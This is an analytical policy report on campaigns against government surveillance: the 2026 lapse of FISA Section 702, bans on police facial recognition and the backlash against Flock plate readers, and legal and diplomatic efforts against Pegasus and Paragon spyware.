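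The Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) made that position harder to defend. Police investigating a bank robbery had used a warrant to make Google identify phones near the scene. The Court ruled six to three that this was a search, although the data covered at most two hours and users had turned on Google's location feature themselves. The majority reasoned that people do not give up their privacy just by using their phones in the ordinary way. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) argues that it would make little sense for that protection to disappear because the government had paid for the data.

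That is probably the better reading, but the government can also argue that, even if phone users have not given up their privacy, the police may buy what any advertiser can buy. No court seems to have ruled directly on this. Laperruque and Ringrose expect a ruling to take years, partly because agencies buy data in secret and people rarely find out that they have grounds to sue. They would prefer Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would ban such purchases. The House passed a version by 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

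### From a tied vote to a lapse

Section 702 has always had an expiry date, which gives reformers a chance to demand changes every few years. In April 2024 a warrant requirement proposed by Andy Biggs, a Republican, failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. Days earlier Donald Trump, then out of office, had told allies in Congress to "Kill FISA", as JURIST recounts in *Controversy and Change* (2024). Congress instead renewed the law for two years. The renewal wrote the FBI's internal approval rules into statute but also widened the range of companies that must help with surveillance.

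| House vote | Republicans for–against | Democrats for–against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013: stop funding the phone-records programme | 94–134 | 111–83 | Failed, 205–217 |
| 2014: bar warrantless searches for Americans | 135–94 | 158–29 | Passed, 293–123 |
| 2015: USA Freedom Act | 196–47 | 142–41 | Passed, 338–88 |
| 2024: require a warrant | 128–86 | 84–126 | Failed, 212–212 |
| 2024: renew Section 702 | 126–88 | 147–59 | Passed, 273–147 |
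| June 2026: short extension | 19 against | 7 for | Failed, 198–218 |

Between 2013 and 2024, support for new limits on surveillance rose from 41 to 60 percent among Republicans who voted and fell from 57 to 40 percent among Democrats. The comparison is rough because the proposals differed. A Democrat was president both times, so opposition to the president cannot explain the change. Many Republicans had come to distrust the FBI, especially after it investigated Trump's 2016 campaign.

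Section 702 was next due to expire in April 2026. Reformers had several bills ready, including the bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act, which would have renewed the law but required a court order to search the collected data for Americans and a warrant to buy their sensitive data. In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), EPIC blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on such reforms. Congress passed short extensions instead, the last of which ran until 12 June.

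By early June negotiators seemed to be moving towards a three-year renewal with moderate reforms but no warrant requirement, NPR reported. Trump then chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte was a housing official with no intelligence background, known for using his post to attack the president's opponents. Even Democrats who had long supported Section 702 refused to renew it while he was Trump's choice. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, compared the appointment to "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old", according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 218 votes to 198, and the authority lapsed the next day.

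The fight over reform had left the programme dependent on a series of short extensions, and it explains at least some of the 19 Republican votes against. Thomas Massie, for example, objected that the FBI could search for Americans without a warrant. But the dispute over Pulte is the most likely reason that Democratic support fell from 147 votes in 2024 to seven. The extension would have had a majority if either 11 Democrats or 11 of its Republican opponents had switched sides. The coalition made the law vulnerable, but it probably could not have caused the lapse without the dispute over Pulte.

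### Collection after the lapse

The surveillance has continued because a transition rule in the 2008 law keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, even if Congress lets Section 702 lapse. The FISA court approved a one-year certification in March 2026, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027.

Some members of Congress doubted that companies would cooperate. Himes said that nobody had tested the theory in court, and a Republican colleague feared that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), however, the transition rule preserves both the companies' protection and their duty to comply, and the FISA court enforced a similar rule in 2008 after an earlier law expired. Goitein told NPR that a company refusing to comply would risk a fine of $250,000 a day.

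Once the orders expire, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause. That would be impractical for 350,000 people, and the government would lack probable cause for most of them. The surveillance might still continue. In June two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order to fill the gap. Much overseas surveillance already takes place outside FISA, without court involvement, so a permanent lapse might move some collection to programmes with fewer safeguards.

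The government wants Congress to restore the law before then. The law's supporters are in a hurry because Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, expects "a very different 702" if the new Congress writes it, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Republican senator Mike Rounds has described a plan to attach a renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. Negotiators from the two chambers had not decided by 18 November whether to include it, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, reports no later decision.

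Democrats are again divided over renewal. Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, favour it before the new Congress arrives. Senator Ron Wyden opposes this without major reforms and says real reform has never felt so close, as reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). EFF objects to using any must-pass bill for renewal, including one to keep the government funded, in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill* (Guariglia, 2026).

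### One demand and many reasons

On 12 November the campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other organisations asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defence bill. The signatories included the ACLU and Color Of Change, a racial-justice group. The statements in Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) show how much their reasons vary. Demand Progress linked the issue to public anger about licence-plate cameras, while the Due Process Institute, a criminal-justice group, complained about backroom deals and an overpowerful executive branch. (Some catastrophic-risk groups have also signed letters on Section 702, which a later section covers.)

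These groups do not have to agree on much because their central demand, a warrant requirement, is narrow. Someone can support it while believing that Section 702 saves lives, as Wyden's supporters often do, or that it is unconstitutional, as EFF does. The FBI's record also helps, because the left and the right each sympathise with some of the FBI's victims. The second demand, closing the data-broker loophole, is compatible with the first because both require the government to go to a judge.

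The coalition has been much better at blocking laws than at passing them. When a surveillance law is due to expire, its supporters have to win a vote to renew it, which gives the coalition leverage. But party leaders can refuse to hold a vote on the coalition's own bills. Thirteen years after Snowden's disclosures, the coalition has ended the bulk phone-records programme but has not won a warrant requirement for Section 702 or a ban on the government buying data.

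Many politicians also change their position depending on who holds power. Trump now wants the law he told Congress to kill in 2024, and Himes is again seeking to renew a power he did not trust Pulte with. The campaign groups have been more consistent. In a June article that appears in Techdirt's *702 reform*, EFF said its demands had been the same under every administration, including when experienced people ran the agencies. That position is also more useful for anyone worried about a future power grab, because Congress cannot know who will run the agencies in five years.

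The narrow demand, a warrant requirement for searching Section 702 data for Americans' communications, would leave out most of the people under surveillance, including anyone abroad who uses an American email service. Even if the campaign in Washington succeeded completely, members of Access Now and the European groups would be as exposed to Section 702 as they are now.

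## City and state bans on police facial recognition

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban police use of facial recognition. By 2024, Vermont and 21 cities or counties had barred their police from using it, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. Virginia and New Orleans have since reversed their bans, and police elsewhere have found ways around theirs.

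### From a camera still to an arrest

A police face search starts with a probe image, often a still from a security camera. Software turns the face into a faceprint, a numerical code for its features, and compares it with faceprints from a database of photographs, such as mugshots or driving-licence pictures. It then lists the closest matches, usually with a score for each. An examiner picks a candidate from the list and sends the name to a detective as a lead. The detective is supposed to find other evidence before asking for an arrest warrant.

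Bad light, low resolution, a hat or a turned head can remove detail the software needs. Some officers have replaced a poor image with a better one of somebody else. Georgetown Law's *Clare Garvie (L’15) of the Center on Privacy & Technology* describes a case in which police searched with a photo of a celebrity and eventually arrested a man for petty theft.

Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. If the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons, a search of ten million photographs would produce about ten false matches. Software with a tenth of that error rate would produce about one, but that person would probably look so much like the culprit that a witness could make the same mistake. If the culprit's photo is not in the database, every match is wrong.

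In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The police investigation led to the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a face search, that of Robert Williams. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) presents Williams's side, but Detroit's police chief at the time also called the investigation "sloppy".

After five months without progress, a detective sent the Michigan State Police a dark, blurry still of the thief, whose cap hid part of his face. The facial recognition search returned an expired driving-licence photo of Williams, a Black man. The state also had a newer photo of him, but it did not come up as a likely match. The report carried a warning in capital letters that it was not probable cause for an arrest. It omitted the match score and the other candidates, and the police investigating the theft did not ask for them.

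A Shinola salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, but the company did not want to make its staff appear in court. A second detective, who had taken over the case, instead showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video and already knew about the face match. The contractor picked Williams. The lineup relied on the same poor footage as the search, so it was not independent evidence.

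The detective's warrant request called the search result a "hit" and did not mention that the contractor had never seen the thief in person. A magistrate approved the request. In January 2020 police arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. By then the department had banned face searches for non-violent thefts, but it had not reviewed earlier leads.

### Detroit's settlement

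Detroit agreed in June 2024 to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The city also accepted new rules, which are attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). Officers may run face recognition searches only with still images, and only when investigating violent crimes or home invasions. They may not use face recognition on live or recorded video, on mobile devices or to check immigration status.

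The most important change is that police now need independent evidence against someone before putting that person in a lineup, as the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) explains. A face match and a lineup together are never enough for a warrant, and two supervisors must approve each request. The department also had to audit earlier arrests that followed face searches. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

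Detroit police ran nine face searches in a year under the tighter policy, according to Biometric Update. That is very few for a large city, so strict rules may reduce use almost as much as a ban.

By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to police facial recognition in the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In one, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking, although she was eight months pregnant and video showed that the suspect was not. The true number is probably higher, because many police forces do not have to disclose that they used a face search. Nobody knows how many searches led to correct arrests, so these cases cannot provide an error rate.

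### Bias findings and current accuracy

Campaigners for the early bans relied heavily on two studies. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses whether a face is male or female. The error rate reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but was at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. The study was good evidence that companies had neglected darker faces, but it did not measure the accuracy of police searches, because guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them. *Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis on police face recognition, makes the common mistake of treating these figures as rates of misidentification.

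The second study, by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2019, did test face matching. False matches were most common for people from West and East Africa and East Asia and least common for Eastern Europeans, and rates differed by up to a factor of 100 between countries. *Should cities ban facial recognition technology?* (Tuxford, 2020) reported this as African-American and Asian faces being misidentified up to 100 times as often as white ones. But the gap varied greatly between algorithms, and NIST found little or no gap in some of the most accurate ones.

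Accuracy has improved since then. In NIST's continuing tests, the best algorithms find the right person in more than 99 percent of searches using clear, front-facing photographs. That is weak evidence of how well they would work on a still like the one in the Williams case. NIST's 2019 study did not use surveillance video, and the ACLU's complaint cites later research in which the racial gap widened with harder images. In a submission to the federal government, the ACLU (2024) argued that accuracy tests do not reflect how the technology performs in real use.

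### How San Francisco won its ban

*San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments* (Mehrotra, 2019) traces the city's ban to the case of Denise Green, a driver whom police wrongly detained after a licence-plate reader made a mistake. Green sued, and the city paid $495,000. According to MIT Technology Review, the police were not using face recognition when the city banned it, which probably made the ban easier to pass.

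ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* lists 27 organisations in the coalition behind the ban. They included EFF, Color Of Change, the Council on American-Islamic Relations' California branch and groups working for homeless and transgender people. Most were on the left, but the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns to limit federal power, also joined. The board passed the law by eight votes to one, according to the ABA Journal. Stop Crime SF, a residents' group, had wanted a moratorium instead.

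The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) bans city departments from obtaining, keeping or using face recognition or any information from it. Departments must log any results that another agency sends and the city did not request. The ordinance does not bind private companies or federal agencies, and the district attorney and the sheriff can claim an exemption in writing.

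The ordinance also covers other surveillance tools, including plate readers, gunshot detectors and software that predicts crime. A department that wants one must report on the tool's cost and its effect on civil liberties. A city technology committee then drafts a policy for using the tool, and the elected board votes on the policy. Departments report on their tools each year, and the city controller audits them.

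Voters weakened this oversight in March 2024 by letting police use a new tool for up to a year before submitting a policy. The face-recognition ban remained in place, but as amended it applies to "City-issued" software and devices. That wording may allow police to run a search on a neighbouring force's software, which the 2019 version clearly prohibited.

### Boston, Portland and Maine

Boston's ban, passed in June 2020, also bars officials from having someone else run a search for them. The police commissioner did not oppose the ban. The city claimed that its police had never used the technology, but records the ACLU obtained showed that Boston detectives had.

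Three months later, Portland, Oregon, banned face recognition by city departments and by private businesses in places open to the public, such as shops. People can sue for $1,000 per day of violation, according to the software vendor Sparkco. Covering businesses matters because their mistakes can also harm people. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and its staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match, the Federation of American Scientists reports. Federal regulators later barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

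Maine's 2021 law is less strict than these city bans but covers the whole state. It prohibits most government use of facial recognition. Police can still ask the state motor-vehicle bureau or the FBI for a search if they have probable cause to believe the person in the picture committed a serious crime. A match alone does not justify an arrest. Because every police force in Maine has to follow the same rule, officers cannot avoid it by asking the next town for help.

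MacMillan (2024), in a Washington Post investigation, found that police in San Francisco and Austin got around their cities' bans by repeatedly asking neighbouring forces to run photos of suspects. San Francisco police did so at least five times, Biometric Update reports. These requests are hard to detect because often only the two police forces know about them. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, said, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it." The Markup (2021) had already reported that police were claiming they could still use face recognition despite bans.

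### The retreats in Virginia and New Orleans

Virginia's ban on face recognition by local police lasted only a year. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022) attributes this and similar reversals to rising crime and lobbying by the technology's developers. The replacement law, in force since July 2022, lets police use software that has scored at least 98 percent in a NIST test. Legislators turned the campaigners' complaint about accuracy into a standard that vendors could meet. The legal study *From Ban to Approval*, as summarised by Biometric Update, argues that the new law does not properly account for the harms of police use.

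The New Orleans city council lifted the city's ban on police facial recognition in the summer of 2022, after homicide reports rose 67 percent over two years compared with the previous two and the police superintendent said officers needed every available tool. Politico's *‘Wholly ineffective and pretty obviously racist’* found that in the first year, searches rarely led to arrests and police used them disproportionately on Black people.

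The city still allowed searches only for specific suspects, but police received live alerts from a private network of face-recognition cameras. Shortly before the Washington Post exposed the practice in 2025, police said they would suspend it. The Marshall Project (2025) notes that supporters credit the cameras with contributing to a sharp fall in crime. Crime also fell in many American cities without such a network, so the fall by itself is weak evidence that the cameras helped.

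### Effects on crime and policing

Taliaferro used data from 293 places in Massachusetts to test whether crime changed more in eight cities that passed bans between June 2019 and December 2021 than in other towns, a method called difference-in-differences. Eleven of the 12 crime measures showed no statistically significant effect at the 10 percent level. The exception was property damage, which rose by an estimated 4.2 incidents per 100,000 people a month, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 0.7 to a rise of 9.2. Testing 12 measures at the 10 percent level would produce about one such result by chance.

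The study was also unlikely to find an effect, because four of the eight cities had no recorded searches of the state's licence photos before their bans. It therefore cannot rule out a modest benefit or harm.

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement* (Kim and Joo, 2025) found that police solved a significantly smaller share of crimes after full bans, with similar effects across races and sexes. This is the best evidence that bans have a downside. However, many of the bans coincided with the pandemic and the 2020 protests, which may have disrupted policing more in those cities than elsewhere.

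Two other studies examined police use of facial recognition rather than bans on it. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 as they adopted the technology at different times. Adoption was associated with less homicide and felony violence, and it did not increase racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022) compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found larger racial disparities in arrests where police used facial recognition. The first study has the stronger design because it tracks the same cities over time, but cities that adopted the technology may also have improved their policing in other ways. The findings on disparities do not necessarily conflict, since the first study's finding covers only arrests for violent offences.

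None of these studies counted face searches before and after a ban, so it is unclear how much the bans changed what police do. San Francisco's ban mainly prevented future use.

### Immigration agents and the revolt against Flock

A city ban does not bind federal agents. In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began giving its agents Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and searches for it in federal databases (a later section covers how the government has merged such databases). Detroit's police may not use face recognition on phones or to check immigration status, but ICE agents in the city can do both.

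Cities control their own cameras, and many have turned against Flock Safety, a company that supplies automatic licence-plate readers. The cameras photograph passing cars and store the images in a database that police can search. Because many forces share their data, an officer in one state may be able to trace a driver in another.

The anti-surveillance group Secure Justice, part of San Francisco's 2019 coalition, has counted 214 cities and counties that have dropped Flock license plate readers since 2021. TechSpot reports that 90 of them did so in August 2026, four times as many as in July. The Institute for Justice (2026), a libertarian law firm, launched its own database of cancelled plate-reader contracts in August. In December, the council president of Columbus, Ohio, announced that the city would not renew its Flock contract, which was due to expire on Christmas Day. Focal News' *Columbus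 City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026) attributes the decision to a year of misuse allegations and a loss of public trust.

Fear of immigration enforcement is one reason some cities are dropping Flock license plate readers, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). TechSpot also mentions the cameras' cost and reports of misuse by police officers. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) reports that Mountain View, California, voted unanimously to end its contract after unauthorised access to its data. Errors still matter too, as they did when Denise Green's case led to San Francisco's ordinance. In *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped* (Feder, 2026), a motoring journalist describes being boxed in by four police cars three months before the city dropped Flock.

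Cities that drop Flock may still use plate readers. Denver cancelled its Flock contract and hired another supplier, Axon, according to the security site breached.company. The switch may solve a problem with Flock's data-sharing or security, but Denver's police can still record where people drive. Other cities, such as Dunwoody, Georgia, have kept Flock.

### If the technology worked perfectly

Supporters of police face recognition argue that better accuracy removes the main objection to it. An accurate search can clear an innocent suspect as well as identify a guilty one, and eyewitnesses also make mistakes, sometimes racially biased ones. If software makes fewer errors than the methods it replaces, a ban could lead to more wrongful arrests.

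This is a good argument for allowing limited searches of still images in serious cases, under rules like Detroit's. Those rules are still needed because officers who trust the software more may check its results less, and the printed warning made no difference in the Williams case.

The argument is much weaker for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits without their taking part. A camera network that does this accurately can record who attends a protest, a mosque or a meeting with a journalist. The San Francisco coalition objected to the government's power "to track and control people going about their daily lives", and that power grows as the error rate falls. Taliaferro cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that face recognition can reduce political unrest, including ordinary protest. (European and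 UN rules on such tracking are part of a later section.)

Campaigners therefore take a risk when they rely mainly on evidence of bias. That evidence persuades legislators because it includes victims and numbers, but vendors can improve their products and ask for the ban to end, as happened in Virginia. Opposition to Flock's plate readers, which record where people drive even when they work perfectly, suggests that the objection to tracking can also win votes.

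Catastrophic-risk groups have more reason to care about tracking than about misidentification, because an accurate system would help a government find organised opponents before they could act. But these groups seem to have played no visible part in the campaigns. None joined the San Francisco coalition, although the Future of Life Institute already existed and MIRI was based across the bay in Berkeley, which was considering its own ban. Williams's lawyers came from the ACLU and the University of Michigan. Encode, which has its origins in criminal justice, would have been the most natural partner, but it was founded a year after San Francisco's vote.

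## Campaigns against commercial spyware after Pegasus

Campaigners against commercial spyware, the phone-hacking software that private firms sell to governments, have mostly targeted the sellers. Their main opponent is NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes Pegasus. City bans on facial recognition, by contrast, restrain the police forces that use the technology.

### How Pegasus gets into a phone

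Pegasus lets its operator read a phone's messages, copy its files, follow its location and switch on its microphone. Encryption does not protect the messages, because the phone has to decrypt them to display them, and Pegasus can read them there. An agency that cannot intercept encrypted messages in bulk can therefore still get them, but only one phone at a time.

The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) describes the simpler kind of attack, "1-click" campaigns that trick WhatsApp users into opening a malicious link to an outside website. A cautious target can avoid these, but a zero-click attack requires no mistake, because it exploits a flaw in code that a phone runs automatically on incoming data. In 2019 Pegasus got into phones through WhatsApp's calling feature, even when nobody answered. Two years later researchers found a version that used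 Apple's iMessage to send PDFs disguised as GIF images, which compromised the phone as it processed them.

Apple fixed that flaw within days of hearing about it, but NSO keeps finding others. A zero-click iMessage attack infected the iPhone of a member of Serbia's student protest movement in December 2025 and January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026).

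Most public evidence of spyware infections comes from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and Amnesty International's Security Lab. Their researchers search a phone's logs and backups for traces such as programs that no legitimate app runs, or connections to servers they have already linked to spyware. Each confirmed case helps them identify others, because the same server or Apple account often turns up on several victims' phones. The method is much better at confirming an infection than at ruling one out, because Android phones keep few useful logs and spyware can delete its traces.

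Apple also warns users it believes are spyware targets. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) treats these warnings as strong evidence of targeting, but not proof of infection. It confirms that Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of the students, was hacked with Pegasus in 2026. For Rade Bajić, who had investigated official corruption as a prosecutor, it reports only an Apple warning.

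### The leaked list of 2021

In July 2021 Forbidden Stories, a journalism non-profit in Paris, and 17 news organisations published the Pegasus Project, an investigation based on a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. They believed NSO's customers had selected the numbers since 2016. Reporters identified the owners of over 1,000 numbers, including about 190 journalists, more than 600 politicians and officials, and several heads of state or government.

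A number's presence on the list did not show that anyone had hacked the phone, or even tried to. NSO denied that the list was of Pegasus targets and suggested that the numbers came from a service for looking up phones on mobile networks. Amnesty examined 67 of the phones and found traces of Pegasus on 37, of which 23 had been infected and 14 showed signs of an attempted infection. The other 30 tests were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone.

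The 67 phones were not a random sample, so nobody can use them to estimate how many of the 50,000 people were hacked. But on some phones, traces of Pegasus began soon after the time recorded on the list, occasionally within seconds, which is hard to reconcile with NSO's explanation. The confirmed victims also included people whose hacking no anti-terrorism purpose could explain, such as the Hungarian investigative journalist Szabolcs Panyi and Hatice Cengiz, the fiancée of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

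### The blacklist and the executive order

The US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, in November 2021. American companies then needed a licence to sell technology to NSO. The department said NSO had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists, officials and others.

The listing hurt NSO. Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) reports that the company has spent nearly $8 million on lobbying in Washington since 2020, and getting off the list is thought to be its main aim. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reported that NSO's lenders, who had lent about $500 million, handed its shares to one of its founders in 2023 after a restructuring, and that American investors agreed in 2025 to buy the company for only tens of millions. The listing was probably not the only cause of NSO's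 financial decline, because the loans had paid for a buyout before it.

In March 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that stops federal agencies from buying commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a risk of misuse by foreign governments. The order denied many spyware firms a customer they badly wanted. But an agency can still use a tool if it certifies that the tool complies, and the criteria do not cover whether an American agency might itself abuse the product.

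### WhatsApp against NSO

WhatsApp and its parent company, Meta, sued NSO in 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 users. A federal judge in California, Phyllis Hamilton, held in December 2024 that NSO had broken federal and state anti-hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. In May 2025 a jury awarded $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages.

CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users* reports that Hamilton reduced the punitive damages to about $4 million that October. She set them at nine times the compensatory damages, which brought the final judgment to $4,447,190, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). That sum is unlikely to deter a company with government clients.

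In the same ruling, Hamilton granted a permanent injunction that forbids NSO to target WhatsApp or its users. This was a bigger threat to the company. NSO had told her that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. So far it has not. The injunction does not cover other companies' apps, and the Serbian student's phone was infected through iMessage about two months after the ruling.

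WhatsApp has also found the injunction hard to enforce. In June 2026 it asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over new phishing attempts. Its evidence was a statement by one Meta engineer, who had found 23 accounts that resembled earlier NSO test accounts. Hamilton refused in October (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). She held that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence.

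WhatsApp had withheld details of how it detects spyware because they would help spyware makers avoid detection. Apple dropped its lawsuit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". The judge's position is also understandable, since NSO can only contest evidence it can examine. Courts could let lawyers and an independent expert see the details in confidence, but Meta would have to trust that nothing leaked.

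The lawsuit may be most useful for the information it has made public. NSO has always said that only its customers operate Pegasus, but documents released in the case suggest that NSO operated it too, according to *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026).

NSO is appealing against the judgment and the injunction. Eleven organisations, among them EFF, CDT and Privacy International, supported WhatsApp in Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, filed another brief, which it describes on its page *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). Victims without a technology company's support have had more trouble getting courts to hear their cases. A US court dismissed a case brought by journalists from El Salvador, who appealed. EPIC's *When Courts Reach the Merits, Spyware Loses* argues that NSO can no longer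 claim American courts are an inconvenient place to litigate, because its witnesses have now testified in one.

### A moratorium or a code of practice

In August 2021 a group of independent UN human-rights experts called on all states to stop selling and transferring surveillance technology until they had rules to ensure that its use respected human rights. The experts cannot bind governments. Costa Rica endorsed a moratorium in 2022, but the main exporters did not.

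Supporters of a moratorium argue that existing controls have failed. NSO points to Israel's strict export licensing, but Krapiva, quoted by Panagiotopoulos, notes that Israel has approved sales to Saudi Arabia, Azerbaijan and Rwanda, among others. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab argues that spyware creates an "unbearable temptation for abuse" wherever governments use it. Poland and Spain, both democracies, have been customers.

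Governments reply that police and intelligence agencies need some way to read the encrypted messages of terrorists and traffickers. This is the strongest argument against a permanent ban, but it is weaker against a pause. However, a pause would give states a reason to develop their own tools, and government hackers are harder to sue than a company.

Britain and France took a milder approach, launching the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to bring together governments, companies and campaigners. In 2025 a group of states backed a voluntary code of practice based on the principles of accountability, precision, oversight and transparency. The code gives campaigners a standard to hold governments to, but no one can enforce it, and Israel was not among its first supporters.

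The process has also been useful to NSO, which advertises its participation and says its safeguards closely match the four principles. British and French officials told Panagiotopoulos that they had never invited NSO and that anyone could respond to the public consultation. The market has kept growing. In April 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated that about 100 countries had access to spyware and other intrusion tools that could be used against British devices.

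### Paragon and the change in American policy

Much of the campaign's progress depended on the Biden administration, and the Trump administration has reversed some of that progress. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people linked to Intellexa, which makes the spyware Predator. Two months later, a Greek court convicted one of them over Predator abuses.

NSO has moved closer to the new administration. In October 2025 it announced that American investors had taken a controlling stake, as SiliconANGLE's *US investor consortium buys controlling stake in spyware developer NSO Group* (2025) reports. The film producer Robert Simonds led the group. A month later NSO named David Friedman, Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and ambassador to Israel, as chairman. The sale needed approval from Israel's defence ministry, and in May 2026 Michigan Public could not establish whether it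 had been completed. Panagiotopoulos points out that a new American corporate structure might make the blacklist redundant, because the list applies only to foreign companies.

Paragon Solutions, an Israeli-founded rival of NSO, is already American-owned. Its product, Graphite, can also infect a phone without the user clicking anything. ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in September 2024, and the White House froze it within weeks to check whether it complied with the executive order. The Trump administration revived the contract in August 2025. By then WhatsApp had found that Graphite was used against about 90 of its users, including journalists and activists. Researchers confirmed several of the cases in Italy.

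ICE closed the contract on 20 January 2026, but its acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress on 1 April that he had approved a commercial spyware tool for investigations of terrorists and fentanyl traffickers. He did not name the tool, which he had certified as complying with the executive order. NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, denied any current relationship with Paragon or its new owner but would not say whether agents could still use Paragon's tools through someone else.

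It is also unclear whether agents get a warrant first, or whether they use the tool inside the United States. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland-security committee, asked about domestic use in a letter the committee published (HSGAC, 2026). His staff had been requesting a briefing since December 2025. The news site 404 Media sued for the contract and received heavily redacted documents (*We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract*).

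The executive order is still in force, and Panagiotopoulos cites reports that the White House does not plan to rescind it. The ICE case shows that an administration can keep the order and still use spyware.

Paragon is about to become part of a listed company. *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Paragon and REDLattice, the security firm it merged with, had combined revenue of $267 million in the year to June 2026, up 29 percent. Paragon's investors give campaigners another target. *Beware of spyware* (Khan and Oribhabor, 2026) describes letters that Access Now sent in September to four pension funds with money in AE Industrial Partners, the private-equity firm that owns Paragon.

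European campaigners are also having trouble. In July they urged the European Commission to act after learning that someone had used Pegasus on a member of the European Parliament's spyware inquiry while the inquiry was under way (Popa, 2026, *EU urged to act after Pegasus hit its spyware inquiry*).

### Lessons for preventing power grabs

Catastrophic-risk groups worry that a few AI companies could sell governments the means to take or keep power. Spyware is a smaller version of that problem, since a few firms sold states a dangerous capability. Campaigners tried to control the suppliers, and the controls slowed the trade but did not end it. NSO lost most of its value, but Paragon grew. A government that cannot buy from one firm can usually buy from another, so a rule that covers every supplier of a capability should work better than a blacklist of the worst offenders.

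It also matters who can undo a control. A new president could lift the sanctions and restart the ICE contract without Congress's approval, whereas NSO has to persuade an appeals court to overturn Hamilton's injunction. This supports putting limits on government use of AI into statutes and court orders.

Poland's experience suggests that spyware suppliers may have access to the data their customers collect. Its previous government used Pegasus against opposition politicians, and in December 2026 prosecutors charged nine people. Prime Minister Donald Tusk, who was himself a target, said in a post that NSO "had full access" to what the spyware collected (Starks, 2026, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). He gave no evidence in the post, and NSO has long denied having such access. But Amnesty told Starks that NSO's internal documents show the company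 monitoring customers' systems, and an earlier investigation found signs that Intellexa could access its customers' systems remotely.

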